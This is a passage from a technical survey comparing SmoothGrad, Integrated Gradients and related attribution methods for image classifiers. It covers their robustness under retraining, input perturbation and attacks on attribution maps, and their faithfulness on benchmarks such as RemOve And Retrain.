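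*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) takes the simpler approach of certifying each pixel separately. It treats an attribution map as a segmentation, in which every pixel receives a label, and applies randomized smoothing to the labels. With two possible labels, such as important and unimportant, the standard result is that a label assigned in a fraction p of noisy copies cannot change within a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The certified map is easy to read because it shows which labels are guaranteed. But as with Sparsified SmoothGrad, the guarantee applies to a thresholded map, not to the averaged gradient.

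### Retraining the model

Ye and Farnia studied whether SmoothGrad maps stay similar when the model is trained again. They argue that this similarity matters most when people use maps to learn about the data, for example to find which part of an eye scan indicates anaemia. Someone investigating why a particular model made a mistake instead needs a map that is faithful to that model, because the model's peculiarities may be the cause.

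Their theory considers two training sets of N examples that differ in a single example. It limits how much this difference can affect the expected distance between a model's map and the average map over all training sets. For the plain gradient, the limit shrinks roughly as 1/N. SmoothGrad multiplies it by a factor that depends on the noise level as

$$\sigma^{-1/(\beta c+1)}$$

Here β measures how quickly the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights, and is unrelated to the β in softplus. The training step size shrinks as c/t, where t is the step number.

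The paper's introduction describes the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but the theorem guarantees less. If βc = 1, halving the limit takes four times as much noise. If βc = 9, it takes 1,024 times as much. Ye and Farnia's estimate of β grows with the square of the image's length and can be enormous, and the guaranteed benefit from smoothing is then almost zero.

The theorem also implies that the stability error approaches zero as σ grows, which is not true of ordinary SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad map of a linear classifier equals its weights at every noise level, so noise cannot reduce the difference between the maps of two retrained linear classifiers. The theorem avoids this case because it assumes that noisy images exceeding a maximum length are rescaled. With enough noise, this rescaling makes the score barely depend on the original image, and the map shrinks towards zero.

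A second result bounds the fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient map of the same model. The bound is $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt d$, where Λ depends on the weights and $\sqrt d$ is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The proof requires activation functions whose slopes change continuously, so it does not apply to ReLU networks. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0.001, noise of σ = 0.01 produces an error of 0.92, and for any smaller σ, a point closer to 0 has nearly the same error.

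Even for smooth networks, the limit is very loose. In a two-layer network whose weight matrices both have norm 1, no two gradient maps can differ by more than 2, and the limit exceeds 2 once σ passes about 0.5% of the pixel range. Because it is an upper limit, it also doesn't imply that fidelity must fall as noise increases, a conclusion that rests on the experiments.

Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate parts of the training data, because retraining a network for every possible replaced example would take far too much compute. They used ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On both datasets, the distance between the two networks' smoothed maps fell steadily as σ rose, while the distance between each smoothed map and the same network's plain gradient map grew.

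The fall in distance is weak evidence that the maps agree, because averaging also reduces their overall magnitude. If smoothing halved every value in both maps, their patterns would stay the same but the distance between them would halve. The structural similarity index (SSIM) and the overlap between each map's 500 highest-ranked pixels are less affected by magnitude. Overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either. The table shows both measures for 512 ImageNet photographs, before and after smoothing with 15% noise and 100 samples. Swin-T is a transformer and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network.

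| Difference between the networks | Gradient: SSIM | Gradient: overlap | Integrated Gradients: SSIM | Integrated Gradients: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (both ResNet-50) | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Training recipe (both ResNet-50) | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 | 0.259 → 0.294 | 0.072 → 0.141 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.141 → 0.180 | 0.053 → 0.112 | 0.249 → 0.279 | 0.064 → 0.150 |
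| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 | 0.172 → 0.202 | 0.031 → 0.088 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 → 0.167 | 0.035 → 0.079 | 0.208 → 0.258 | 0.041 → 0.109 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

Smoothing raised the overlap in every row, usually about doubling it, but agreement remained low. For the two ResNet-50 networks trained on different data, an overlap of 0.122 means the maps share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, compared with about 57 without smoothing and about five expected by chance. Sampling error lowers the smoothed scores somewhat, so maps averaged over more samples would probably agree better.

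SSIM improved less consistently. It did not change for the gradient maps of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, and it fell for their Integrated Gradients maps. It also fell, from 0.872 to 0.846, for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. Grad-CAM maps already looked much alike before smoothing, so smoothing had little room to raise their SSIM.

Higher agreement between maps is not necessarily an improvement. An edge detector ignores the model, so its maps would be perfectly stable under retraining and could look like plausible explanations, yet they would contain no information about the model. Smoothing could make two networks' maps agree because it reveals evidence that both networks use, or because it hides real differences between them. A useful control would be to smooth the maps of a trained network and one with random weights. If smoothing raised their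 agreement as much as it does for two trained networks, the gain would not be evidence that the trained networks make their predictions for the same reasons.

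## Robustness compared with path-integral methods

Averaging gradients around the image gives a more robust map than averaging them along a path in some settings but not in others. In attacks on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with 50 gradients per map, SmoothGrad maps changed less than Integrated Gradients maps. Neither method was clearly ahead on small images, and Integrated Gradients maps changed less on an adversarially trained classifier. The two averages remove different kinds of variation, and path methods also depend on a baseline, which SmoothGrad does not need.

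### How fast each attribution can change

Suppose the class score contains the term 0.15·sin(20x), where x is the value of one pixel. The gradient of this term is 3·cos(20x), which changes at a rate of up to 60 per unit of x.

For a single-pixel image, completeness makes the Integrated Gradients attribution equal to the score difference between the image and the baseline. With a baseline of 0, this difference is 0.15·sin(20x), which changes at a rate of at most 3. Integrating the gradient divides the ripple's amplitude by its frequency, 20, which cancels the factor of 20 introduced by differentiation.

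SmoothGrad keeps the factor of 20 but also multiplies the gradient by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. With σ = 0.2, this multiplier is $e^{-8}$, or about 1/3,000, which reduces the maximum rate from 60 to 0.02.

The last column of the table gives the range of each attribution near x = 1 as the ripple rises and falls. The score for this column also includes a slow trend, sin(x).

| Method | Largest value from the ripple | Largest rate of change | Attribution near x = 1, with the trend |
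|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 60 | −2.46 to 3.54 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.529 to 0.531 |

The SmoothGrad row is for infinitely many samples. With 50 samples and the same noise reused for every image, the ripple remains at a typical height of 3/√50, or 0.42, and the attribution near x = 1 varies between about 0.1 and 0.95. Integrated Gradients is steadier for this pixel at that sample size, because 50 evenly spaced points approximate its integral to within 0.07. SmoothGrad needs about 1,000 samples to make the ripple as small, relative to the trend, as it is in Integrated Gradients.

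### Why the rates are in different units

The rates of 60, 3 and 0.02 cannot be compared directly because the attributions are not all in the same units. Gradients and SmoothGrad attributions measure the change in score per unit of pixel value. Integrated Gradients multiplies by a difference in pixel values, so its attributions are in units of score. If the same image is stored with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and the model is otherwise unchanged, the gradient's rate is divided by 255² and becomes 0.0009, while the Integrated Gradients rate is divided by 255 and becomes 0.012. The gradient then appears 13 times steadier than Integrated Gradients.

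Dividing each rate by the attribution's largest value removes the units, but for the ripple alone this gives 20 for all three methods. Averaging makes the map more robust only because it shrinks the ripple relative to the rest of the map.

Experiments therefore need measures that ignore the overall scale. Three are common, and each misses something:

- **Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two maps. A few very large entries can determine the result.
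- **Rank correlation** compares the order of all the entries. It gives the thousands of faint background pixels as much weight as the bright ones.
- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that stay in the top k. It ignores everything below them.

Multiplying by the image can also make maps look stable. When two gradient maps of unrelated, normally distributed values are multiplied by the same image, with pixel values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the absolute values of the products have a correlation of about 0.3, all of it from the image. A fair comparison with Integrated Gradients should therefore either multiply the SmoothGrad map by the image too or compare the gradient averages before any multiplication.

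### Saturation

Local averaging does worse than path-integral methods where the score is flat. For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, and SmoothGrad returns the share of noisy copies that fall below 1. This share is 0.02 at σ = 0.5 and 0.31 at σ = 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the full contribution, 1. If x ranges from 0 to 2, these values of σ are 25% and 100% of the range, so SmoothGrad corrects for saturation only with noise that would obscure most photographs.

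Smoothing also makes this attribution less stable. If x falls from 2 to 1.8, SmoothGrad at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.02 to 0.05 because x is closer to the corner at x = 1. The plain gradient stays at 0 and the Integrated Gradients attribution stays at 1, so both are robust here. Integrated Gradients is also complete, whereas the plain gradient misses the pixel's contribution.

### Paths that run along a border

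When an image has more than one pixel, averaging gradients along a line removes only the variation along that line. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that two nearby images can lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the score. The straight lines from the baseline to the two images may then pass through different regions.

The function max(x₁, x₂), which a max-pooling layer computes, is an extreme case. On the line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the image (1, 0.99), x₁ is always the larger value, so Integrated Gradients attributes 1 to the first pixel and 0 to the second. For the image (0.99, 1), the attributions are 0 and 1. A change of 0.01 in each pixel reverses the map, and using more points on the line would not prevent this. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives 0.53 and 0.47 for the first image, and 0.47 and 0.53 for the second.

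The jump is this sharp because the baseline lies exactly on the border x₁ = x₂. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the attributions are 0.50 and 0 for the first image and 0.48 and 0.02 for the second. Borders in trained networks rarely pass through the black image, because the units have biases. But the example shows that there is no general limit on how fast Integrated Gradients can change in a ReLU network.

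SmoothGrad has such a limit at infinitely many samples. Besides the one proportional to 1/σ, Wang and colleagues prove one for scores that never exceed F in absolute value:

$$\text{rate of change} \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}$$

For the ripple, F is 0.15, so the limit at σ = 0.2 is 7.5. The limit based on the steepest gradient is 12, and the true maximum is 0.02. The paper also derives a noise level above which SmoothGrad's limit is lower than the plain gradient's. However, comparing two upper limits does not show which map changes less.

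Completeness gives Integrated Gradients some protection against attacks. If an attack leaves the class score unchanged and the baseline is fixed, the attributions must still add up to the same total, so the attack can only move attribution between pixels. However, the max example shows that an attack may be able to move all of the attribution.

### What the baseline and path add

The user's choice of baseline can change an Integrated Gradients map, although a fixed baseline does not itself make the map vary when the image changes. For a linear score with weight w on a pixel of value 0.9, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.9w with a black baseline and −0.1w with a white one. The gradient and SmoothGrad both give w.

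*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) shows the same effect in photographs of dogs. A baseline of the opposite colour to the dog gives attribution to more of the dog's pixels, while a baseline of the same colour gives it to more of the background. In one example, the choice of baseline affects whether the model seems to use a white dog as evidence for "Labrador retriever".

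Drawing baselines at random avoids relying on a single arbitrary baseline but adds sampling error. If the baseline depends on the image, as a blurred copy does, changing the image moves both ends of the path, which adds another source of variation.

The attributions also depend on the path. For x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), two paths can both satisfy completeness and still disagree: the straight line gives each pixel ½, while a path that raises x₁ before x₂ gives everything to x₂.

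Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how much the choice of path matters in practice. Their method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, then introduces the largest components first. These usually hold the broad shapes, so fine detail enters later. The straight-line path introduces all components at the same rate, and they argue that this collects noisy gradients early on.

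One study compared path-integral methods on ImageNet with ResNet-18, using 200 steps per map and scoring each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score. The straight line scored 0.159, a path that first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients scored 0.251, a path from a blurred image scored 0.312, and the study's own path scored 0.342. These scores measure faithfulness, not robustness, and the comparison does not include SmoothGrad. However, the differences show that the result for one path should not be taken to represent all path-integral methods.

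### Attacks with 50 gradients per map

In 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced several attacks on attribution maps in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. The top-k attack searches for a small change to the image that lowers the attribution of the k highest-ranked pixels without changing the predicted class. The mass-centre attack moves the centre of the attributions as far as possible, and the targeted attack moves attribution to a place the attacker chooses.

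Wang and colleagues compared both families under the top-k attack and the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues. To equalise computation, they used 50 gradients each for SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and UniGrad, which averages gradients over uniform noise. The attacks ran for 50 iterations and could change each pixel by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps out of 255. Integrated Gradients started from a black baseline, and the attack code multiplied the other maps by the image so that all the maps had the same units.

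The experiments used ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and 64-by-64-pixel flower photographs, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The paper reports the area under each curve over the four attack strengths on a logarithmic scale. The table shows averages for the top-k attack, calculated by dividing these areas by the width of the scale. Higher values mean the map changed less.

| Model and measure | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | UniGrad |
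|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: cosine similarity | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10: rank correlation | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10: top-20 overlap | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Flowers: cosine similarity | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Flowers: rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Flowers: top-80 overlap | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet: cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
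| ImageNet: rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet: top-1,000 overlap | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained: cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained: rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained: top-1,000 overlap | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

On the ordinary ImageNet model, SmoothGrad did better than Integrated Gradients on every measure. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients did slightly better in all three rows, though under the other attack SmoothGrad did slightly better on cosine similarity and top-20 overlap. UniGrad's overlap of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with its unremarkable scores in the two rows above, so it is weak evidence of robustness.

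SmoothGrad used noise of 20% of the image's range on ImageNet and 10% on the two smaller datasets, so local averaging may have helped more on ImageNet because of the stronger noise rather than the larger images. Testing both noise levels on each dataset would separate the two explanations.

The type of training mattered more than the type of averaging. The plain gradient of the adversarially trained ImageNet model had a cosine similarity of 0.90, higher than any averaged map of the ordinary model. Integrated Gradients became the most robust method for the adversarially trained model, probably because the gradients near the image already varied little, so local smoothing had little to remove.

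Wang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss. Under the top-k attack, the penalty raised the cosine similarity to 0.88 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. An older penalty designed for Integrated Gradients raised that method's similarity to 0.98, but the network reached only 49.5% training accuracy, compared with about 81% with the curvature penalty.

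These scores may overstate the robustness of every method, because the attacks were probably not the strongest possible. In another experiment, on 200 ImageNet images, the researchers attacked only the plain gradient map and then measured how much the other maps changed. The similarity was 0.73 for Integrated Gradients and 0.84 for SmoothGrad, almost the same as when the attacks targeted those methods directly (0.75 and 0.84). An attack aimed at a method should change its map at least as much as an attack aimed at the plain gradient, and usually more. For SmoothGrad, random sampling may have made the attack direction too noisy to follow.

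Sampling error also puts SmoothGrad at a disadvantage in this comparison, since Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline has none. This error may be why SmoothGrad's rank correlation on CIFAR-10 fell below that of the plain gradient. A control without an attack would show how much of each score comes from sampling error.

### Recent benchmarks

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* tests both families with random changes to the input instead of attacks. Max Sensitivity is the largest change in a map among randomly perturbed copies of the input, so lower scores are better. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, one of which, PVT, is a transformer. GradientShap is related to Integrated Gradients and draws its baselines at random.

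| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.952 | 0.639 | 0.788 | 1.400 |
| VGG11 | 0.898 | 0.781 | 0.752 | 1.086 |
| PVT | 1.034 | 0.569 | 1.374 | 2.471 |

SmoothGrad was more stable than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and much more stable on the transformer, where Integrated Gradients was less stable than the plain gradient. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients was slightly more stable than SmoothGrad. GradientShap was the least stable of the four methods on all three networks, as we would expect if random baselines add sampling error. The benchmark runs each method at only one setting, so it cannot show which method would improve more if it computed more gradients.

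FusionGrad, which adds noise to the weights as well as the image, scored worse than SmoothGrad on all three networks, at 0.855, 0.955 and 0.979. Averaging out more sources of noise takes more samples, so when samples are limited, the weight noise can make a map less stable.

*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) compares SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients at 50 gradients each, but it tests whether the maps highlight the right place, not whether they are stable. Three of the four tasks use 8 by 8 pixel images whose class depends on a four-pixel shape. The fourth uses a ResNet-18 and rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects. The table shows the overlap between the highlighted area and the correct one. The "fixed map" is the average squared gradient over the training set, so it is the same for every image.

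| Task | Random map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Fixed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape brighter than background, fixed place | 0.059 | 0.218 | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| Shape multiplies the background, fixed place | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.165 | 0.337 |
| Shape in random place and orientation | 0.061 | 0.540 | 0.242 | 0.080 |
| Rendered scenes | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.179 | 0.149 |

Whether SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients does better depends on the task. In the second task, the gradient at the shape's pixels is proportional to a random background, and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random map. In the third, Integrated Gradients found the shape far better than SmoothGrad did. On the rendered scenes, the order also depends on the measure. SmoothGrad ranks higher in the table, but the highest-ranked pixel fell on a correct object in 29% of images for Integrated Gradients and 11% for SmoothGrad.

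The fixed map is perfectly robust to input changes because it does not depend on the image. It did best when the shape was always in the same place and barely better than chance when the shape moved. A method could therefore get the best score in every robustness comparison without using the image it is supposed to explain.

### Smoothing Integrated Gradients

Combining the two averages can deal with both ripples and saturation. The simplest version adds the same noise ε to the image and the baseline, so that the whole path shifts sideways, and averages the results:

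$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')+\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]d\alpha$$

The expectation is the gradient of the smoothed model $\bar S_c$, so this is Integrated Gradients applied to $\bar S_c$, and the attributions add up to $\bar S_c(x)-\bar S_c(x')$. If only the image receives noise and the baseline stays fixed, as when a program applies SmoothGrad to an existing Integrated Gradients routine, they add up to $\bar S_c(x)-S_c(x')$.

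With σ = 0.2, the hybrid reduces the largest rate of change caused by the ripple from 3 to 0.001. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, it still gives an attribution of almost exactly 1, because the noise hardly affects either end of the path. For max(x₁, x₂) with σ = 0.1, it gives about 0.51 and 0.48 for the image (1, 0.99) and the reverse for (0.99, 1), so the jump disappears too.

Running a 50-point path for each of 50 noisy copies takes 2,500 gradients. Adding fresh noise at every point of a single path takes only 50. The noise shifts the point where each gradient is computed but leaves the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ unchanged. The result has the same expected value, up to the error of the discrete sum, but more sampling error than with the full 2,500 gradients. Averaging over several such paths reduces the sampling error without computing many gradients with the same noise.

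Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, tested SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and expands it again, to predict each attribution map from the image alone. Tan reasons that a good method should follow rules that another network can learn. Tan prefers this test to perturbing the images, because perturbed images may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

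The final score is learnability multiplied by separation. Learnability measures how well the predicted maps match the real ones, and separation measures how much more alike the predicted maps are within a class than between classes. The test used handwritten digits and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy.

| Measure | Integrated Gradients | With SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top 25% of pixels | 0.543 | 0.508 |
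| Rank correlation | 0.254 | 0.351 |
| Ordinary correlation | 0.441 | 0.473 |
| Learnability (average of the three) | 0.413 | 0.444 |
| Separation between classes | 0.485 | 0.960 |
| Final score | 0.200 | 0.426 |

The final score more than doubled, and nearly all the gain came from separation. Learnability rose by only 8%, and the overlap of the top-ranked pixels fell. The plain gradient improved similarly, from 0.241 to 0.514.

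The result is at most indirect evidence of input robustness. A map that changes smoothly with the image should be easier to predict from the image, but Tan never compared the maps for an image and a slightly altered copy. Tan also does not give the noise level or the number of samples, so we cannot compare the methods at the same amount of computation. If the program ran a whole path for every noisy copy, the smoothed maps required many times more gradient computations than the unsmoothed ones.

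Ye and Farnia also smoothed Integrated Gradients in their retraining experiments and usually found better agreement between networks, but they tested a different kind of robustness.

### Paths that stay near the image

Other hybrids, such as Local Path Integration and Local Attribution, keep the path but move the baseline close to the image. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta propose another, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, which starts the path from the nearest image that the model assigns to a different class. They argue that a path from a distant black image collects gradients from decision boundaries that have little to do with the image being explained.

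The direction of a short path affects what the attributions measure. If a method used Gaussian noise to scatter its baselines evenly around the image and averaged the path integrals, the attributions would add up to $S_c(x)-\bar S_c(x)$, the difference between the score and its smoothed version. Like SmoothTaylor, the method would measure curvature instead of contributions.

Starting from a decision boundary avoids this problem because the baseline lies in a meaningful direction. It can also handle saturation. If the class in the min(x, 1) example changes at x = 0.5, the path from there to x = 2 includes part of the slope, and the attribution is 0.5, whereas a baseline at x = 1.5 would give 0.

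The evaluation of the boundary method used 1,500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50. In the ordinary network, the method placed 54% of its attribution inside the box around the labelled object, compared with 55% for SmoothGrad and 50% for Integrated Gradients from a black baseline. In an adversarially trained network, the figures were 74%, 62% and 65% respectively. The boundary method therefore had no advantage over SmoothGrad on this measure in the ordinary network, although it did better on the paper's three other localisation measures. The methods also differ in how much computation they need, because finding a nearby boundary requires several adversarial attacks on each image.

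They also report that the distance between the boundary maps and ordinary Integrated Gradients maps fell from 17.07 in the ordinary network to 0.69 in an adversarially trained one. This suggests that the choice between a local and a distant baseline matters less in a robust model. But the distance depends on the scale of the maps, and adversarial training tends to make gradients smaller, so part of the fall may come from smaller attribution values. Comparing the maps by cosine similarity, which ignores scale, would show how much.

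None of these tests measures how the boundary map responds to small changes in the image, and in theory it can change abruptly. For example, suppose the score is min(x₁, x₂) and the class changes where the score reaches 0. For the image (0.5, 0.51), the nearest boundary is at x₁ = 0, and the first pixel receives the whole attribution of 0.5. For (0.51, 0.5), the nearest boundary is at x₂ = 0, and the second pixel receives the whole attribution. Using a baseline on the nearest boundary avoids the arbitrary choice between black and white, but it can make the attribution unstable when a different boundary becomes the nearest. Averaging over noisy copies of the image would make the change more gradual, but each copy would need its own boundary search.

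## Whether smoother maps are more faithful

Many users take the clean look of a SmoothGrad map as a sign of faithfulness, meaning that the map correctly identifies the pixels the classifier's output depends on. The argument behind this has two premises:

1. The speckle in a gradient map carries no information about what the model uses.
2. Averaging over noisy copies of the image removes the speckle and nothing else.

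Both premises are doubtful. If they were true, the averaged map would show what the model uses at least as well as the gradient map does, but direct tests of that conclusion give conflicting results.

### Speckle as sensitivity

The entries of a gradient map are exact derivatives, so the speckle always reflects a real response to vanishingly small changes. The argument for smoothing depends only on the weaker claim that the speckle reveals nothing about larger changes. For the pixel with score sin(t) + 0.15·sin(20t), the ripple 0.15·sin(20t) supplies 90% of the mean square of the derivative but only about 2% of the variance of the score. A reader can therefore ignore the ripple when predicting the effect of a large change to the pixel, but not when looking for the smallest change that lowers the score.

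In real networks, some of the rapid variation seems to matter. Mehrpanah and colleagues point to earlier work in which changing a single pixel fooled a classifier. In their experiments, networks with more rounded ReLUs had smoother gradient maps but reached lower validation accuracy, even after long training. They attribute the lower accuracy to the networks using less high-frequency information. These networks also trained more slowly, which may explain part of the difference.

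### The gap between a model and its smoother substitute

Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured how much smoothing removes. They treat a smoothed map as the gradient of a substitute model $\tilde f$ and define the explanation gap as its squared distance from the gradient of the real model $f$, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f) = \int \big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla\tilde f(x)\big\|^2\,dx$$

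The gap is zero for the plain gradient map. They call a small gap faithfulness, but it corresponds to what we have called fidelity, meaning closeness to the gradient map. A large gap does not show that smoothing removed anything useful. For the pixel above with σ = 0.2, averaging removes the ripple and leaves 98% of the slow trend, almost exactly as the second premise requires, yet the gap is 90% of the gradient's mean square.

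Most explanation methods never construct their substitute model, so the experiments use a stand-in for the gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues convert each map's values to ranks, compute how its power is spread over spatial frequencies ω, and take the average frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Here $S$ is the map's spatial power spectrum, scaled to sum to 1. The stand-in is the absolute difference between a map's EF and the gradient map's EF. The table shows averages over 1,000 images, in the paper's units. The first two networks are small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, and the others are pretrained ImageNet models.

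| Network | EF, gradient | EF, SmoothGrad | EF, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SmoothGrad | Gap, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.396 | 0.104 | 0.007 |
| Small network, rounded ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.205 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by 27% in the small ReLU network, but by only 6% in ResNet-50 and less than 1% in the transformer. The small network, where the effect was largest, is also the least realistic of the three, and its training was stopped at 60% validation accuracy to keep the comparison with the rounded version fair. Where the effect was small, averaging may have removed little, or sampling error may have added fine-grained variation back into the map.

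A more basic weakness of the stand-in is that it does not change when a map is shifted or rotated. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a map turned by 90 degrees would have a gap of zero while highlighting the wrong pixels. Likewise, the near-zero gaps for Integrated Gradients show only that its maps are about as grainy as gradient maps, not that they highlight the same pixels. The study shows that SmoothGrad can change the grain of a map considerably, but not whether the lost grain was informative.

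### Removing pixels and retraining

The deletion score tests faithfulness more directly by removing the highest-ranked pixels. But images with missing pixels look unlike the training images, so the classifier may fail regardless of which pixels are removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced a trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on such images reached 63.5%.

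Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network each time:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A map counts as better when accuracy is lower, because the removed pixels must have held more information about the class. The table shows results for two photo datasets, averaged over five training runs. With no pixels removed, accuracy was 84.5% on Food101 and 66.7% on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. The three noise-based methods used 15 samples per map.

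| Ranking used | Food101, 50% removed | Food101, 90% removed | Birdsnap, 50% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.8 | 68.4 | 51.1 | 38.1 |
| Gradient | 83.1 | 78.4 | 58.3 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8 | 80.9 | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 83.1 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 64.8 | 8.3 | 33.0 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 67.4 | 15.7 | 33.2 | 9.2 |

Plain SmoothGrad did worse than the gradient map, which did worse than a random ranking. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy on Food101 by only 1.4 percentage points. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

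### What the test rewarded

The sign of the attributions explains part of SmoothGrad's poor result. The test ranked signed maps from the most positive value to the most negative, so removing 90% of the pixels left those with the most negative derivatives. The classifier may depend on these pixels as strongly as on those with the most positive derivatives.

A second experiment by Hooker and colleagues supports this reading. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels, replaced the rest and retrained the model. With the top 10% of pixels kept, accuracy on Food101 was 83.3% for SmoothGrad, 78.8% for the gradient, 73.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 68.1% for a random choice. SmoothGrad was the best of these four, although it was the worst when they removed the highest-ranked pixels instead. Models retrained on only SmoothGrad's top 10% or only its bottom 10% of pixels reached almost the same accuracy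 (83.3% and 83.1%), as we would expect if informative pixels were at both ends of the ranking. Hooker and colleagues give the keeping test less weight because it separates the methods less clearly.

A fairer removal test would rank SmoothGrad's pixels by the absolute value of the average. Hooker and colleagues found that ranking single gradient maps by magnitude made them slightly better than random, but they didn't publish accuracies for SmoothGrad ranked this way. Readers may mistake their results for the squared variant for this missing test, because *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses "SmoothGrad Squared" for the square of the average, which gives the same ranking as the absolute value. Hooker and colleagues instead average the squares.

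SmoothGrad-Squared is the sum of VarGrad and the square of SmoothGrad. VarGrad discards the average derivative, which is all that SmoothGrad keeps, but it still scored about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared on Birdsnap, so most of the gain must come from the variance. If ROAR measures faithfulness, the first premise is wrong, because the pixels whose derivatives vary most between noisy copies are the ones that hold the information.

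Sampling error may explain why neither squaring nor averaging was enough alone. Suppose a pixel's derivative is normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times its mean. With 15 samples, the standard error of the SmoothGrad value is 2.6 times that mean, so the pixel ranking is mostly chance. A single squared derivative has a relative error of about 140%. Averaging 15 squares reduces this to about 37%, which gives a fairly steady estimate of the derivative's typical size.

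### The advantage of blurry maps

Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The shape of the removed area may affect the benchmark result more than the reason for choosing it. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs, neither of which uses the model. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a whole bird that way. Any method that removes large connected areas could therefore easily beat the original benchmark's random baseline, which removed scattered pixels.

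They then blurred finished attribution maps with a Gaussian filter and repeated the test on three datasets. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Before any blurring, fine-scale variation in the removal masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

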